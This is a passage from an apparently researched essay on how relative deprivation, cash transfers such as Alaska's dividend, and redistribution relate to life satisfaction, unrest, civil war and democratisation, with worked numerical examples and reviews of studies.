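If people judge their lives by comparison, a payment to one household could make its neighbours less satisfied. Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro (2019) looked for this effect in Kenya. Neighbours of people who received cash from GiveDirectly became less satisfied with their lives, and their well-being fell by about half as much as the recipients' rose. If this were generally true, a payment that affected two neighbours would produce no net gain in well-being. But the neighbours were no less happy in their daily lives, and no more stressed or depressed.

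In contrast, a larger Kenyan trial by Dennis Egger and colleagues, including Haushofer, found no significant change in well-being among households that lived near recipients but received nothing. McGuire and colleagues also found no significant harm to non-recipients when they pooled the available evidence.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. The index in the Egger study combines depression, happiness, life satisfaction and stress. If only life satisfaction fell, as in the 2019 study, the other three measures could hide the change. Recipients also spend money locally, which may raise their neighbours' incomes and offset some envy. On present evidence, a large loss to neighbours is unlikely, but a modest fall in their life satisfaction is plausible.

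Any such loss would also inflate the gains measured in trials that use neighbours as the control group. If recipients gain 0.10 SD and these neighbours lose 0.05 SD, the measured gain is 0.15 SD. Of the 37 studies, only 17 clearly kept recipients and the comparison group in separate places.

### Alaska's dividend

Participants in cash transfer trials know that the payments will end, so the best place to see what people come to expect from a payment with no end date is Alaska. The state puts part of its oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and since 1982 it has paid almost every resident, children included, a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The fund grew to $91.9 billion by 2026 and supplies about two-thirds of the revenue that the state can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). A larger dividend therefore leaves less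 money for schools and roads.

For decades a formula in state law set the amount of Alaska's dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, and residents got $1,022 each where they had expected about $2,000. Opponents sued, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depends on a yearly decision by the legislature, like other spending. The next year Mike Dunleavy won the governorship with a promise to pay the full amount and make up for the cuts, but he could not get the legislature to do so.

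The argument has continued since. Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that the legislature set the 2026 dividend at $1,000 and added $200 for energy costs, for nearly 600,000 people. Under the old formula, which is still law, each would have received roughly $3,900, according to Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column*. Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, counts the $2,700 difference as a tax and quotes the economist Matthew Berman, who called the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". The cut takes 9 per cent of a $30,000 income and 0.9 per cent of a $300,000 one.

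Whether people see a cut to a payment as a tax or as a smaller gift depends on whose money they think it was. In June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). That is more than eight years of payments at the 2026 rate. Someone who thinks the state owes her $3,900 a year would see it as about two and a half years' worth, and a poor exchange for a permanent right.

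Alaska's dividend is good evidence that people come to treat a payment as an entitlement. Campaigners compare the cheque with what the legal formula would pay, rather than with no cheque, and ten years after the first cut a politician who wanted to abolish the dividend felt he had to offer a buyout. But the law set out what Alaskans could expect, so their sense of being owed may come from the formula more than from getting used to the payments. The evidence also comes from one state with no comparison group, and the political dispute doesn't show how satisfied ordinary residents are.

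Alaska shows little sign of the escalating demands that Aristotle feared. The first dividend, in 1982, and the basic payment of 2026 were both $1,000, but prices more than tripled in between, so the 2026 payment was worth less than a third as much. The dividend's defenders mostly want the old formula back, and they have pursued this through courts, elections and newspaper columns. Legislators have continued the payment but kept it well below what the formula would provide.

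A temporary payment doesn't seem to create such loyalty. Vivalt and colleagues report that three years of $1,000 a month did not change recipients' political preferences or how much they took part in politics. The thousand recipients were strangers chosen at random, and they knew when the money would stop. By contrast, almost every voter in Alaska gets the dividend on about the same day each year and can blame a particular politician when it shrinks.

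## When discontent about inequality turns into unrest

Alaskans fought the cut to their dividend in the courts and at elections, but they did not riot. Growing dissatisfaction has to lead people beyond lawsuits and voting to bring down a very unequal society. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about when it does.

### Revolts in good years

The French politician and historian Alexis de Tocqueville, in *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789* (1856), argued that the French revolted when their conditions were improving. He wrote that France grew richer faster in the twenty years before 1789 than in almost any period since. Tax collectors became gentler, and the king spent more on relief for the poor. Yet hatred of the old institutions grew, especially where reform had gone furthest. Around Paris, peasants' property was safer and their taxes fairer than in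 neighbouring districts, and the region became a centre of the Revolution. In Brittany and near the mouth of the Loire, where the old order had changed least, people took up arms against the Revolution.

Tocqueville thought that people endure an evil patiently while it seems inevitable, but find it intolerable once they can imagine escaping it. He also thought that removing some abuses draws attention to those that remain. He noted that the brief detention of the playwright Beaumarchais caused more fuss in Paris than Louis XIV's dragonnades had, when soldiers moved into Protestants' homes to force them to convert.

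His other, less famous explanation was the state's debt. By 1789 the state owed nearly 600 million francs, mostly to people who were in debt themselves. It had always been a bad payer, but far more families now lent to it, sold to it or worked for it, so its failures to pay made more enemies. Merchants, manufacturers and bondholders, normally the people most loyal to any government, became the most eager for reform.

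The comparison between regions is weak evidence, because Paris and Brittany differed in many ways besides the pace of reform. Peasants in western France rebelled largely over conscription and the treatment of their priests. The harvest of 1788 had also failed, so many of the people who rioted in 1789 were hungry, even if the previous twenty years had been prosperous.

In 1962 the American political scientist James Davies combined prosperity and hunger in one theory, arguing that revolution is most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a short, sharp reversal. On a chart, living standards rise and then fall like an upside-down J, while expectations keep rising. His main examples of this J-curve were a rebellion in Rhode Island in 1842, the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952.

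The earlier formula for hedonic adaptation shows why a fall in income hurts more after a climb. A woman whose income rises by $2,000 a year is always $4,000 ahead of the income she is used to, and her satisfaction stays at 5.4. Suppose her income reaches $60,000 and then drops to $52,000. By then she is used to $58,000, so her satisfaction falls to 4.4, a full point lower than when she earned the same $52,000 five years earlier. If she had also expected another $2,000 raise, her income is $10,000 below what she expected.

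Davies picked countries that had revolutions and then looked for the curve. A test of the theory also has to include countries that had the curve but no revolution, such as the United States, where income per person fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, after a decade of growth, and the government survived.

### The gap between what people expect and what they can get

Ted Gurr generalised the theory in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). *Ted Gurr Relative Deprivation*, a textbook chapter, quotes his definition of relative deprivation as "a discrepancy between value expectations and value capabilities". Value expectations are the living conditions people think they are entitled to, and value capabilities are those they think they can get and keep. So people can be deprived relative to their own past or their hopes, as well as to their neighbours. Gurr distinguished three ways this gap can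 open. The table illustrates them with invented incomes, and everyone starts out expecting $50,000 and able to get it.

| Form of deprivation | Income people come to expect | Income they can get | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decremental: conditions get worse | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Aspirational: expectations rise | $60,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Progressive: both rise, then conditions get worse | $60,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 |

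Progressive deprivation is Davies's J-curve. Insatiable wants could produce aspirational deprivation, the only one of Gurr's three forms that doesn't require anyone's income to fall. But Gurr counted people as deprived only if they lacked something they felt entitled to. A millionaire who would like twice as much money isn't deprived in this sense unless she thinks she is owed it.

Gurr tested the theory by comparing countries, measuring deprivation with trends in trade, the cost of living, economic growth and news reports of crop failures. In *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation*, Pettigrew (2015) objects that national statistics can't show whether anyone felt deprived, because individuals feel deprived, not societies. He adds that sociologists largely abandoned the concept of relative deprivation because it failed to live up to exaggerated early claims about protest. In *Why Men Rebel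 Redux*, Gurr looked back after forty years and still thought that researchers should start from people's state of mind, though he had come to speak of grievances and a sense of injustice.

### When the other lane moves

Hirschman's tunnel analogy explains how the same inequality can be harmless at one time and dangerous at another. Drivers stuck in one lane of a tunnel feel hopeful when the other lane starts moving, because the jam ahead has probably cleared, but they become furious if their own lane never moves. In *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, Hirschman and Rothschild (1973) treat other people's progress as information about one's own prospects.

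Suppose a clerk earns $20,000 while some of her old classmates have risen to $40,000. She thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of joining them within five years, so her expected income is $26,000. Five years later no one's income has changed, but she now puts her chance at 5 per cent, which lowers her expected income to $21,000. The Gini coefficient would be the same in both years, although her expected gain has fallen from $6,000 to $1,000.

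People can lose patience with inequality without any visible event, so a government that has enjoyed years of patience gets little warning. Unassuming Economist's *Remembering Albert Hirschman's Tunnel Effect* lists Nigeria, Pakistan, Brazil and Mexico as Hirschman's examples of countries where people left behind came to suspect that development would never reach them. Nigeria had just fought a civil war over secession, and Pakistan had split in two. Hirschman thought people's early hope of sharing in development would be weak in such divided countries. If the people getting ahead belong to another ethnic group or region, the rest learn little about their own chances from that success and may see it as favouritism.

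The theory's weakness is that it doesn't predict how long patience lasts. Developing Economics' *Revisiting Hirschman's Tunnel Effect and Its Relevance for China* (2018) reported that Chinese people seemed generally satisfied with rising inequality, but that it was unclear how long this would last. Even if they are still patient in twenty years, that wouldn't disprove the theory, because the anger could still come later.

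### Resentment and protest

Surveys can show whether people who feel deprived are more likely to act. In *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation* (2012), Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues combined 210 studies covering 186,073 respondents. They began with more than 860 studies and discarded three-quarters, often because the researchers had inferred deprivation from people's incomes or backgrounds instead of asking how they felt.

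The average correlation between relative deprivation and its supposed effects, such as protest, crime, prejudice and ill health, was 0.14, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. For collective action, which included approving of political violence as well as protesting, it was 0.15. At that strength, deprivation accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences between people in these outcomes. If half of a population felt deprived and we split everyone into a more and a less protest-prone half, about 57 per cent of the deprived would be in the more protest-prone half, compared with about 43 per cent of everyone else.

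People's resentment at having less than others usually predicted their behaviour better than whether they said they had less. Studies that measured only whether people had less found a correlation of 0.07 with individual behaviour such as theft or drinking, while those that also measured feelings or a sense of unfairness found 0.16. In the nine projects with direct questions about anger or resentment, the average was 0.34, but these covered only 2,036 people. Across all the tests of collective action, questions about feelings predicted behaviour no better than questions about having less.

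Whose disadvantage people resent seems to matter more for protest. University teachers who were angry that their whole faculty was underpaid were more willing to protest, with a correlation of 0.33, while those angry about their own pay reported more stress. When Smith and colleagues included only good measures that matched personal grievances with personal outcomes and group grievances with group outcomes, the average correlation between grievances and outcomes rose to 0.23.

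A review of 65 studies found a correlation of 0.34 between feelings of injustice and collective action, even though the questions didn't mention any comparison. People who feel wronged may act without comparing themselves to anyone richer. But nearly all of this research questioned people only once, so it can't rule out that protesting makes people feel wronged.

These results weaken the link between falling satisfaction and unrest. Smith and colleagues point out that the 0-to-10 ladder of life satisfaction measures how far people are from the best life they can imagine, rather than from the life they think they deserve. A population's score could fall because people have got used to their wealth, without their resenting anyone.

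### Civil wars and inequality between groups

Two influential studies, by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler (2004) and James Fearon and David Laitin (2003), found that countries with more economic inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, were no more likely to have a civil war, the extreme form of unrest. Collier and Hoeffler argued that grievances are too common to explain civil war, since almost every society has groups with complaints but few have wars. On this view, rebellion depends on opportunity, which is greater in poor countries with weak states and remote territory where fighters can hide.

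A Gini coefficient doesn't show who the rich and the poor are. Imagine two countries that both have a Gini of 0.25, with the poorer half of the population getting a quarter of the income. In the first, two ethnic groups have the same mix of rich and poor. In the second, all the poor belong to one group and all the rich to the other. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014), in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, argue that such indicators don't capture inequality between groups or the exclusion of some groups from power.

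In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011) measured the economic gap between ethnic groups directly. They laid maps of where the groups live over a grid of the world's economic output, and estimated each group's output per person (g) as a multiple of its country's average (G). Their measure of inequality is the square of ln(g/G), which is zero for a group at the average and the same for a group at half the average as for one at twice the average. They checked which groups became involved in a new civil war between 1991 and 2005.

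Groups far above or below the average fought more often. The estimated odds of entering a civil war in a given year are about 2.3 times as high for a group with half or twice the average output as for a group at the average, and about eight times as high for a group with a third or three times the average. Exclusion from national government multiplies the odds by about 3.2, whatever the group's wealth. In the imaginary countries above, the poor group in the second would have about 2.3 times the odds of either group in the first, although both countries have the same Gini coefficient.

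Rich groups may rebel because they believe they are paying for everyone else. Slovenia and Croatia, the richest parts of Yugoslavia, broke away. Aristotle similarly warned that the upper classes would resent equal property.

These odds multiply a small risk, because only about one group in a hundred entered a war in any year. The main analysis includes just 42 such cases, and the wealth estimates come from a single year, 1990. The effect appeared in wars over territory but not in wars over control of the government. A poor class that lives all over a country has no territory to secede with, so the study provides little evidence about the gap between workers and owners. Its estimates also suggest that doubling a country's income per person cuts the odds of war by about 45 per cent.

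### Inequality as people imagine it

People can resent inequality only if they believe it exists. In *Misperceiving Inequality*, Gimpelson and Treisman (2018) used several large international surveys and found that ordinary people have little idea how unequal their country is, whether inequality is rising, or where they stand in the income distribution. People's demand for redistribution and the conflict they reported between rich and poor were strongly correlated with the inequality they perceived, but not with the actual level.

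This is another possible reason why Gini coefficients did not predict civil wars. A country can grow much more unequal without people noticing, or become angry about inequality while it is falling. Perceptions can also change quickly, as they probably did when Norwegians could suddenly look up each other's incomes online. But the result has a weakness, because perceived inequality and reported conflict are both opinions. Even if nobody is fighting, someone who thinks the rich have rigged everything will probably say both that his country is very unequal and that rich and poor are in conflict.

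### Why very unequal societies can last

Sparta lived for centuries off the helots, a subject population who farmed the land and far outnumbered the citizens. Fear rather than contentment kept them at work, and Aristotle wrote that they were always lying in wait for Sparta's misfortunes. Their great revolt came after an earthquake struck Sparta around 464 BC, and many of them gained their freedom only when an army from Thebes invaded about a century later. The helots had good reason to rebel all along, so Sparta's weakness, rather than their grievance, explains the timing.

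Even where repression is mild, discontented people have to organise, and each has a reason to leave it to the others. Suppose 10,000 tenants could each save $500 a year by forcing their landlord to cut rents. Each protester has a 1 per cent risk of an eviction that would cost her $20,000, so her expected cost is $200. If all the tenants join and win, they gain far more than they risk. But if one more protester raises the chance of success by one in ten thousand, joining gains her an expected five cents a year, and she will get the lower rent anyway if the others succeed. The economist Mancur Olson described this free-rider problem in 1965.

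Ethnic groups are better placed to get people to take part, because they already have networks, leaders and ways of punishing those who don't. Cederman and colleagues add that once a civil war has begun, staying at home may be no safer than fighting. The poor of a large country often share little except their poverty, which may be one reason ethnic rebellions are easier to organise than rebellions of the poor.

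Some people also don't resent their position, either because they think they deserve it or because they compare themselves with others who are no better off. Pettigrew recalls that Stouffer's wartime surveys also found black soldiers in southern camps more satisfied than those in northern camps, although the South was strictly segregated. Stouffer reasoned that they compared themselves with the black civilians around them, and not with black soldiers in the North, whom they never saw. An unjust order can last a long time if the people at the bottom mostly see each other, but it is less secure when they can see how everyone else lives.

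### Rebels and voters

Discontent about inequality therefore leads to organised violence only under several conditions. People must believe that a gap exists and that things could be different. They must see the gap as unfair to people like themselves, not just as a personal disappointment. They also need a group that can act together, and a state too weak or divided to stop it. The evidence for the roles of the group and the state is the strongest, because it comes from actual wars. Surveys support the role of unfairness, though the correlations are modest. The idea that people hope for change before they become angry rests mostly on well-chosen historical examples.

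Elections make some of these conditions unnecessary. A voter who resents the rich needs no weapons and little courage, and politicians do the organising. She can also vote for someone who promises to punish the rich, or some other group, by ignoring the courts and the press. The political scientists Eli Rau and Susan Stokes reported in 2025 that income inequality is among the strongest predictors of whether elected leaders will erode a democracy, and that old and wealthy democracies are at risk too. Because they compared countries, they can't show that resentment is the reason. National wealth makes civil war much less likely, but their findings suggest it may do less to protect a very unequal democracy from its own voters' choices.

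## What redistribution can and cannot stabilise

A government that fears angry voters or crowds can offer people a share of the wealth. It can guarantee everyone a minimum income, limit how many times richer the richest may be than the rest, or spread ownership of companies, land and other assets. People call all three redistribution, and they can look identical at first, but their differences appear when the economy changes.

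### Floors, limits and shares

Suppose an owner receives $1 million a year from her assets, and ten workers earn $20,000 each. The government can tax her to raise every worker's income to a floor of $30,000. It can cap the highest income at 30 times the lowest and give the excess to the workers. Or it can give the workers a tenth of her assets. Each policy leaves the owner with $900,000 a year and each worker with $30,000. The table shows what happens if wages stay the same while the income from the assets doubles or halves.

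| Arrangement | Boom: each worker | Boom: owner | Slump: each worker | Slump: owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of $30,000 | $30,000 | $1.9 million | $30,000 | $400,000 |
| Limit of 30 to 1 | $55,000 | $1.65 million | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| A tenth of the assets | $40,000 | $1.8 million | $25,000 | $450,000 |

The floor protects the workers in a slump but gives them nothing in a boom, when the owner's income rises from 30 times a worker's to 63 times. The limit gives them the most in a boom. In a slump, though, the owner has only 25 times a worker's wage, so the limit no longer makes her pay anything and the workers lose a third of their income. Under every arrangement, the boom widens the dollar gap between the owner's income and a worker's, from $870,000 to at least about $1.6 million.

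The income people say they need rises with other people's incomes, so an income floor fixed in dollars will come to seem too low. A government can tie the floor to the median income instead, but then it has to raise more money every time the median goes up.

The arrangements also differ in how easily a government can withdraw them. A legislature can lower a floor in a single budget, while taking back shares means expropriating people. Alaska's dividend mixes the two, since it comes from a publicly owned fund but is in practice a floor that politicians can lower.

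### Who gains from a transfer

Whether taking $100,000 from the owner and giving $10,000 to each worker makes people more satisfied depends on what they care about. By the logarithmic formula, the owner loses ln(1,000,000/900,000), or 0.105, and each worker gains ln(30,000/20,000), or 0.405. Together, the ten workers gain about 38 times what she loses. On the Swedish figures, each worker would rate her life 0.3 to 0.4 points higher out of ten, and the owner would rate hers about 0.1 points lower. Some of this change would probably fade as they got used to the money.

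The whole gain from the transfer remains if people care only about the ratio of their income to the average. The transfer doesn't change the average, so each person's ratio changes by the same percentage as their income. Growth that raises all incomes by the same percentage leaves these ratios unchanged, so if comparison cancels the benefits of growth, that is an argument for redistribution.

If people care only about rank, the transfer achieves nothing, because the owner is still the richest and the workers are still equal to each other and below her.

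Redistribution only partly helps workers who care about the gap between themselves and the top. Their incomes rise by half, but the gap shrinks by only 11 per cent, from $980,000 to $870,000. If all incomes then grow by 2 per cent a year, the gap returns to $980,000 after about six years. If the tax misses some millionaires, the gap between those millionaires and the workers shrinks by only 1 per cent.

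### A promise the rich cannot keep

The rich can also redistribute wealth to avoid a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poor people who would use it to tax them, instead of just giving them some money.

In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority, and conditions sometimes favour a revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth. The poor share what is left, and the rich lose everything. So when a revolt is likely, the elite would rather pay the poor than face it. Once the danger has passed, the elite has no reason to go on paying, and the poor know this.

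Suppose the owner can transfer at most $100,000 a year, and that a revolt would ruin so much that each worker would end up with $27,000 a year for good. In dangerous years the owner tops the workers up to $30,000, and in quiet years she leaves them on $20,000. If three years in ten are dangerous, a worker can expect $23,000 on average and does better by revolting. The owner can prevent this only by giving the workers the vote, because they will then set the tax themselves and get $30,000 every year. If eight years in ten are dangerous, the average is $28,000. The workers accept the payments, and the owner keeps her power. (These averages ignore the fact that people prefer to have money sooner.)

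In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a well-organised poor majority is less likely to get the vote, because its constant threat of revolt makes redistribution reliable. They use this to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

The model doesn't divide countries that neatly. If the workers expect to get the vote the next time a revolt threatens, they may accept one more payment now, so the owner is tempted to keep delaying the vote. But if she always delays, they will stop expecting it and revolt. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected their proposition about when elites extend the vote.

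Britain is Acemoglu and Robinson's most detailed case. Parliament widened the vote in 1832, after farm labourers had rioted in 1830, and again in 1867, a year after riots in London's Hyde Park. But the 1832 act fits their model badly, because it brought the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. In the model, a reform that keeps the poor in a minority of voters promises them nothing. Osborne (2017) argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misinterpreted statements by the prime minister, Earl Grey, which they had quoted as evidence that he feared revolution. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* proposes instead that Grey's party mainly wanted to constrain the executive. The 1867 act is better evidence, because it made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring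 democratisation* adds that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all reformed after revolutions broke out in France and parts of Germany in 1848.

Governments may be able to solve the commitment problem by giving people assets instead of the vote. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter of its farmland between 1949 and 1953, when both governments feared that communism would spread from China. In a second version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people can invest only if they have a minimum income. A single transfer that lifts the poor above this minimum lets them build up wealth as fast as the rich, so inequality stops growing and later threats are easier to defuse. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why the two countries stayed fairly equal and became democracies only much later. Both were also harsh police states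 with American military support, so land reform can't be the only reason they stayed calm.

The poor also have a commitment problem. Rulers might give up power in return for compensation, but nobody can guarantee that their successors will pay it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson that year's economics prize, says harmful institutions often persist because of a commitment problem.

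### Transfers, budget cuts and unrest

The best evidence that government spending reduces unrest over several decades comes from India. Justino's *Carrot or stick?* (2011) used data on Indian states to compare transfers with policing, and found that transfers reduced unrest more and cost less over the medium term. Policing reduced unrest only briefly, if at all, and Justino reports in *Tackling civil unrest* that its continued use either made little difference or led to more riots. *Civil Unrest and Government Transfers in India* examines spending on social services in the 16 largest states from 1960 to 2011.

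Justino's statistical method accounts for the effect of riots on government spending, but a state that runs good schools and clinics probably governs well in other ways too, which could also reduce rioting. Riots in India are also often between religious groups or castes. So the findings support public services as a way to keep order, but they don't show whether narrowing the gap between rich and poor would do the same.

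People react much more strongly when a government takes something away. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth counted the general strikes, riots, anti-government demonstrations, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the *New York Times* reported from 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. A country averaged fewer than 1.4 such events in years when public spending rose. Moderate cuts made no difference. The average was 2.7 when a government cut spending by more than 3 per cent of national output, and about 4 when it cut 5 per cent or more.

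A slump could cause both the cuts and the unrest, but the link remained when Ponticelli and Voth controlled for economic growth and, for the years after 1970, unemployment. Because governments tend to copy their neighbours, they also estimated the effect using only the part of each cut that the neighbours' earlier budgets predicted. For a cut of 2.5 per cent of output, this method gave an estimate of 1.7 extra events per 10 million people, compared with 0.16 from the simple comparison. Ponticelli and Voth suggest that the simple comparison understates the effect because governments avoid cuts when they expect trouble. The estimates are so far apart that the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

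Tax rises had almost no effect on unrest, even though they leave people with less money, as spending cuts do. Ponticelli and Voth don't test why, but people may feel entitled to a pension or subsidised service they already have, as many Alaskans do to their dividend. In France in 1995, most of the protests came right after the prime minister, Alain Juppé, presented his cuts to parliament, so people were reacting to what they expected to lose.

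The effect appeared only in democracies, where protesting is safer, and consisted mainly of strikes, riots and demonstrations, so it is evidence about protest more than about revolution. A government that wants calm takes a risk if it sets a generous floor that it can't afford to maintain.

### Two programmes in the Philippines

Whether aid reduces violence also depends on who would lose if it succeeded. The Philippine government ran two anti-poverty programmes at about the same time, through the same agency and in similar regions, while it was fighting communist and Islamist insurgents. Violence rose with one programme and fell with the other.

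The programme that went badly paid for roads, schools and clinics, which villagers chose at public meetings. Only municipalities below a wealth cutoff qualified, so *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Johnston and Felter, 2014) compares those just below it with those just above. Casualties were much higher in the municipalities that qualified, mostly because insurgents attacked while officials were still preparing the projects. CISAC, the Stanford research centre where Felter worked, reports in *Felter* that attacks rose by 110 to 185 per cent, which would mean 550 to 930 additional casualties nationwide over three years.

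Crost and colleagues think the insurgents wanted to sabotage the projects because success would have won people over to the government. *Aid Under Fire*, an earlier version of the study by Crost and Johnston, links the violence to the commitment problem. A government strengthened by a project has less reason to honour an earlier deal with the rebels, so the rebels fight before the project can strengthen it. Casualties stayed high only while the project lasted.

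The other programme paid poor families about $200 to $370 a year if their children went to school and got vaccinated. Crost, Felter and Johnston (2014), in *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence*, used a World Bank experiment that randomly chose 65 of 130 villages to start in 2009, two years before the rest. In the first year, violent incidents dropped sharply in those 65 villages but kept rising in the others. The military also judged that insurgents had less influence in the villages that started early. Nearby villages seemed slightly calmer too, so the fighters had probably not just moved there.

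The money went mostly into bank accounts, which left the insurgents little to attack. The payments may also have made people more supportive of the government or less willing to risk their income by fighting. Officials recalled that in Basilan, a violent southern province, wives pressed their husbands to hand in their guns so that the family would not risk losing the money.

In the second year the effect seemed smaller. Crost and colleagues suggest that gratitude to the government may have faded as people got used to the money, though the difference could be due to chance. Before the programme these villages averaged 0.1 incidents a year each, or six or seven a year across 65 villages, so a few more or fewer would change the result.

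A much larger experiment in Niger found no calming effect from cash transfers. The government assigned the transfers at random among nearly 4,000 villages over seven years. *Cash and Conflict* (Premand and Rohner, 2024) reports a short-term rise in conflict of 0.63 percentage points, largely because foreign rebel groups such as Boko Haram carried out more attacks. Cash transfers don't guarantee peace, because an armed group that benefits from a weak state has a reason to attack any programme that makes the state popular, however grateful the recipients are.

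### Voters who want less redistribution

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that poor people who get the vote will use it to redistribute as much as the economy can bear. This follows a standard argument by the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard (1981) that the further the median voter's income falls below the average, the more she gains if the state taxes everybody and shares out the proceeds. More unequal countries should then redistribute more, but the pattern is weak, and among European countries in 2014 those with more inequality had slightly lower top tax rates.

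Gradstein and Ventura (2026), in *Social Status, Inequality, and Redistribution*, explain this with people's concern for status. In their model, each generation of parents votes on a tax and decides how much to invest in their children. They care about what the family consumes, what their child will earn and their child's status, which is

status = γ × (child's income / average income).

The factor γ measures how much status matters, and it increases as incomes spread out. When inequality grows, the median voter has more to gain from taxing the rich, but her child's status also matters more, and high taxes would make status matter less. If she cares enough about status, she votes for lower taxes. This makes the next generation more unequal, and its voters want even lower taxes.

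Two countries with the same kind of voters could therefore settle at different outcomes, one with high taxes and low inequality and the other with low taxes and high inequality, depending on how unequal each was to begin with. Gradstein and Ventura point out that public social spending rose from about 12 to 30 per cent of national output in France between 1960 and 2016, and from about 6 to 16 per cent in Australia. Both shares grew to about two and a half times their 1960 level, and France stayed well ahead. If the model is right, it is easier to win support for redistribution before the gaps are wide.

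The result depends on the strange assumption that poor parents gain as much as rich ones from living in a more status-conscious society. Parents' satisfaction depends on the logarithm of status, which is ln γ plus the logarithm of the income ratio, so a rise in γ adds the same amount for everyone. People with low status seem more likely to prefer that status matter less. If γ instead multiplied the logarithm of the ratio, a parent who expected her child to have a below-average income would want a lower γ, and so higher taxes.

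The survey evidence supports only part of the argument. Gradstein and Ventura analysed about 375,000 answers to the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2022. People who said it was important to them to be rich and own expensive things were less likely to want the government to reduce income differences. But those who cared most and those who cared least differed by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, less than half the difference between the highest and lowest income groups. This association also isn't evidence that inequality makes people want riches.

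Even so, the model shows that the vote works as a promise to protect poor people's future income only if they want to use it for redistribution, and they may not.

### Weaker incentives and unwilling payers

A transfer may lead both those who pay for it and those who receive it to work or invest less. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people can move their capital out of the taxed economy into untaxed production at home. If capital earns 10 per cent in the market and 6 per cent at home, everybody moves it once the tax takes more than 40 per cent of the return, and the government collects nothing. This limits how much a democracy can offer the poor, and if the limit is too low, giving them the vote won't prevent a revolt.

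The economist Arthur Okun (1975) compared redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket. In the example of the owner and the ten workers, even if $97,000 of the $100,000 leaked away and each worker got only $300, the workers' total gain in well-being would still be larger than the owner's loss. But this counts only one year. If the tax leads the owner to invest less every year, the workers' wages may grow more slowly, and after a few decades the workers could be worse off.

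Taxes can also raise average income. In an extension of Gradstein and Ventura's model, people with different skills need each other, as a surgeon needs competent nurses. High taxes discourage parents from investing in their children, but they also spread education more evenly, which can make the economy more productive. Which effect is larger depends on how much a shortage of skill at the bottom holds everyone else back.

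Adding up gains and losses also ignores how people will respond politically. The workers gain $10,000 each, while the owner loses ten times as much and can afford to fight back. The rich can resist taxes quietly, by funding a party or moving their money abroad, so the weak link between tax rises and unrest doesn't mean that they accept their taxes. Some resistance has been violent, and Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Theory of Political Transitions*, mention many Latin American military coups that aimed to reduce redistribution. A transfer large enough to satisfy the poor could therefore provoke the rich, especially if it relies on limiting top incomes, which would affect them most.

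### Fair shares and equal shares

People may not want equality. The psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom (2017) argue that unfairness bothers people, not inequality itself, and that people confuse the two because they so often occur together. When fairness and equality conflict, people prefer a fair but unequal division to an equal but unfair one. In one experiment they discuss, children aged six to eight had to share out five erasers between two boys who had tidied their room. Most chose to throw the fifth away rather than give one boy more. But when they heard that one boy had done more work, they gave him the extra eraser.

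On this view, a transfer calms people only if it corrects something they consider unjust. Some people may welcome a tax on an inherited fortune but be indifferent to, or annoyed by, a cap on the earnings of a footballer they admire. The three ways of sharing wealth would then differ in how people see them as well as in how much they pay. Workers may see income from their own shares as theirs by right, but the same sum from a tax on the owner as charity or as something taken from her.

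The preference for fairness doesn't mean that people approve of current inequality. Starmans and colleagues cite a survey by Michael Norton and Dan Ariely (2011), in which Americans said that the richest fifth should ideally own about 32 per cent of the country's wealth, almost three times as much as they would give the poorest fifth. The richest fifth actually owned about 84 per cent. People's idea of a fair society may be unequal and still require a lot of redistribution.

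### Did violence do the levelling?

The historian Walter Scheidel is the most pessimistic about peaceful redistribution. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), he argues that since the Stone Age, large reductions in inequality have nearly always come from mass-mobilisation wars, violent revolutions, state collapse or deadly plagues. In Japan, the top 1 per cent's share of income fell from about 20 per cent in 1938 to about 6 per cent in 1945. In western Europe, the Black Death killed so many workers that the survivors could demand much higher wages.

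His argument is strong on how rarely peaceful reform has produced levelling on that scale. It is weaker as a forecast, because a search for sudden drops in inequality will mostly find disasters and will miss a welfare state that keeps inequality from rising for fifty years. Income inequality has also fallen without a war or a revolution, as it did in most Latin American countries in the 2000s. In the figures that Acemoglu and Robinson use, the Gini coefficient for England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, well before the world wars, although the economic historian Charles Feinstein disputed the underlying estimates.

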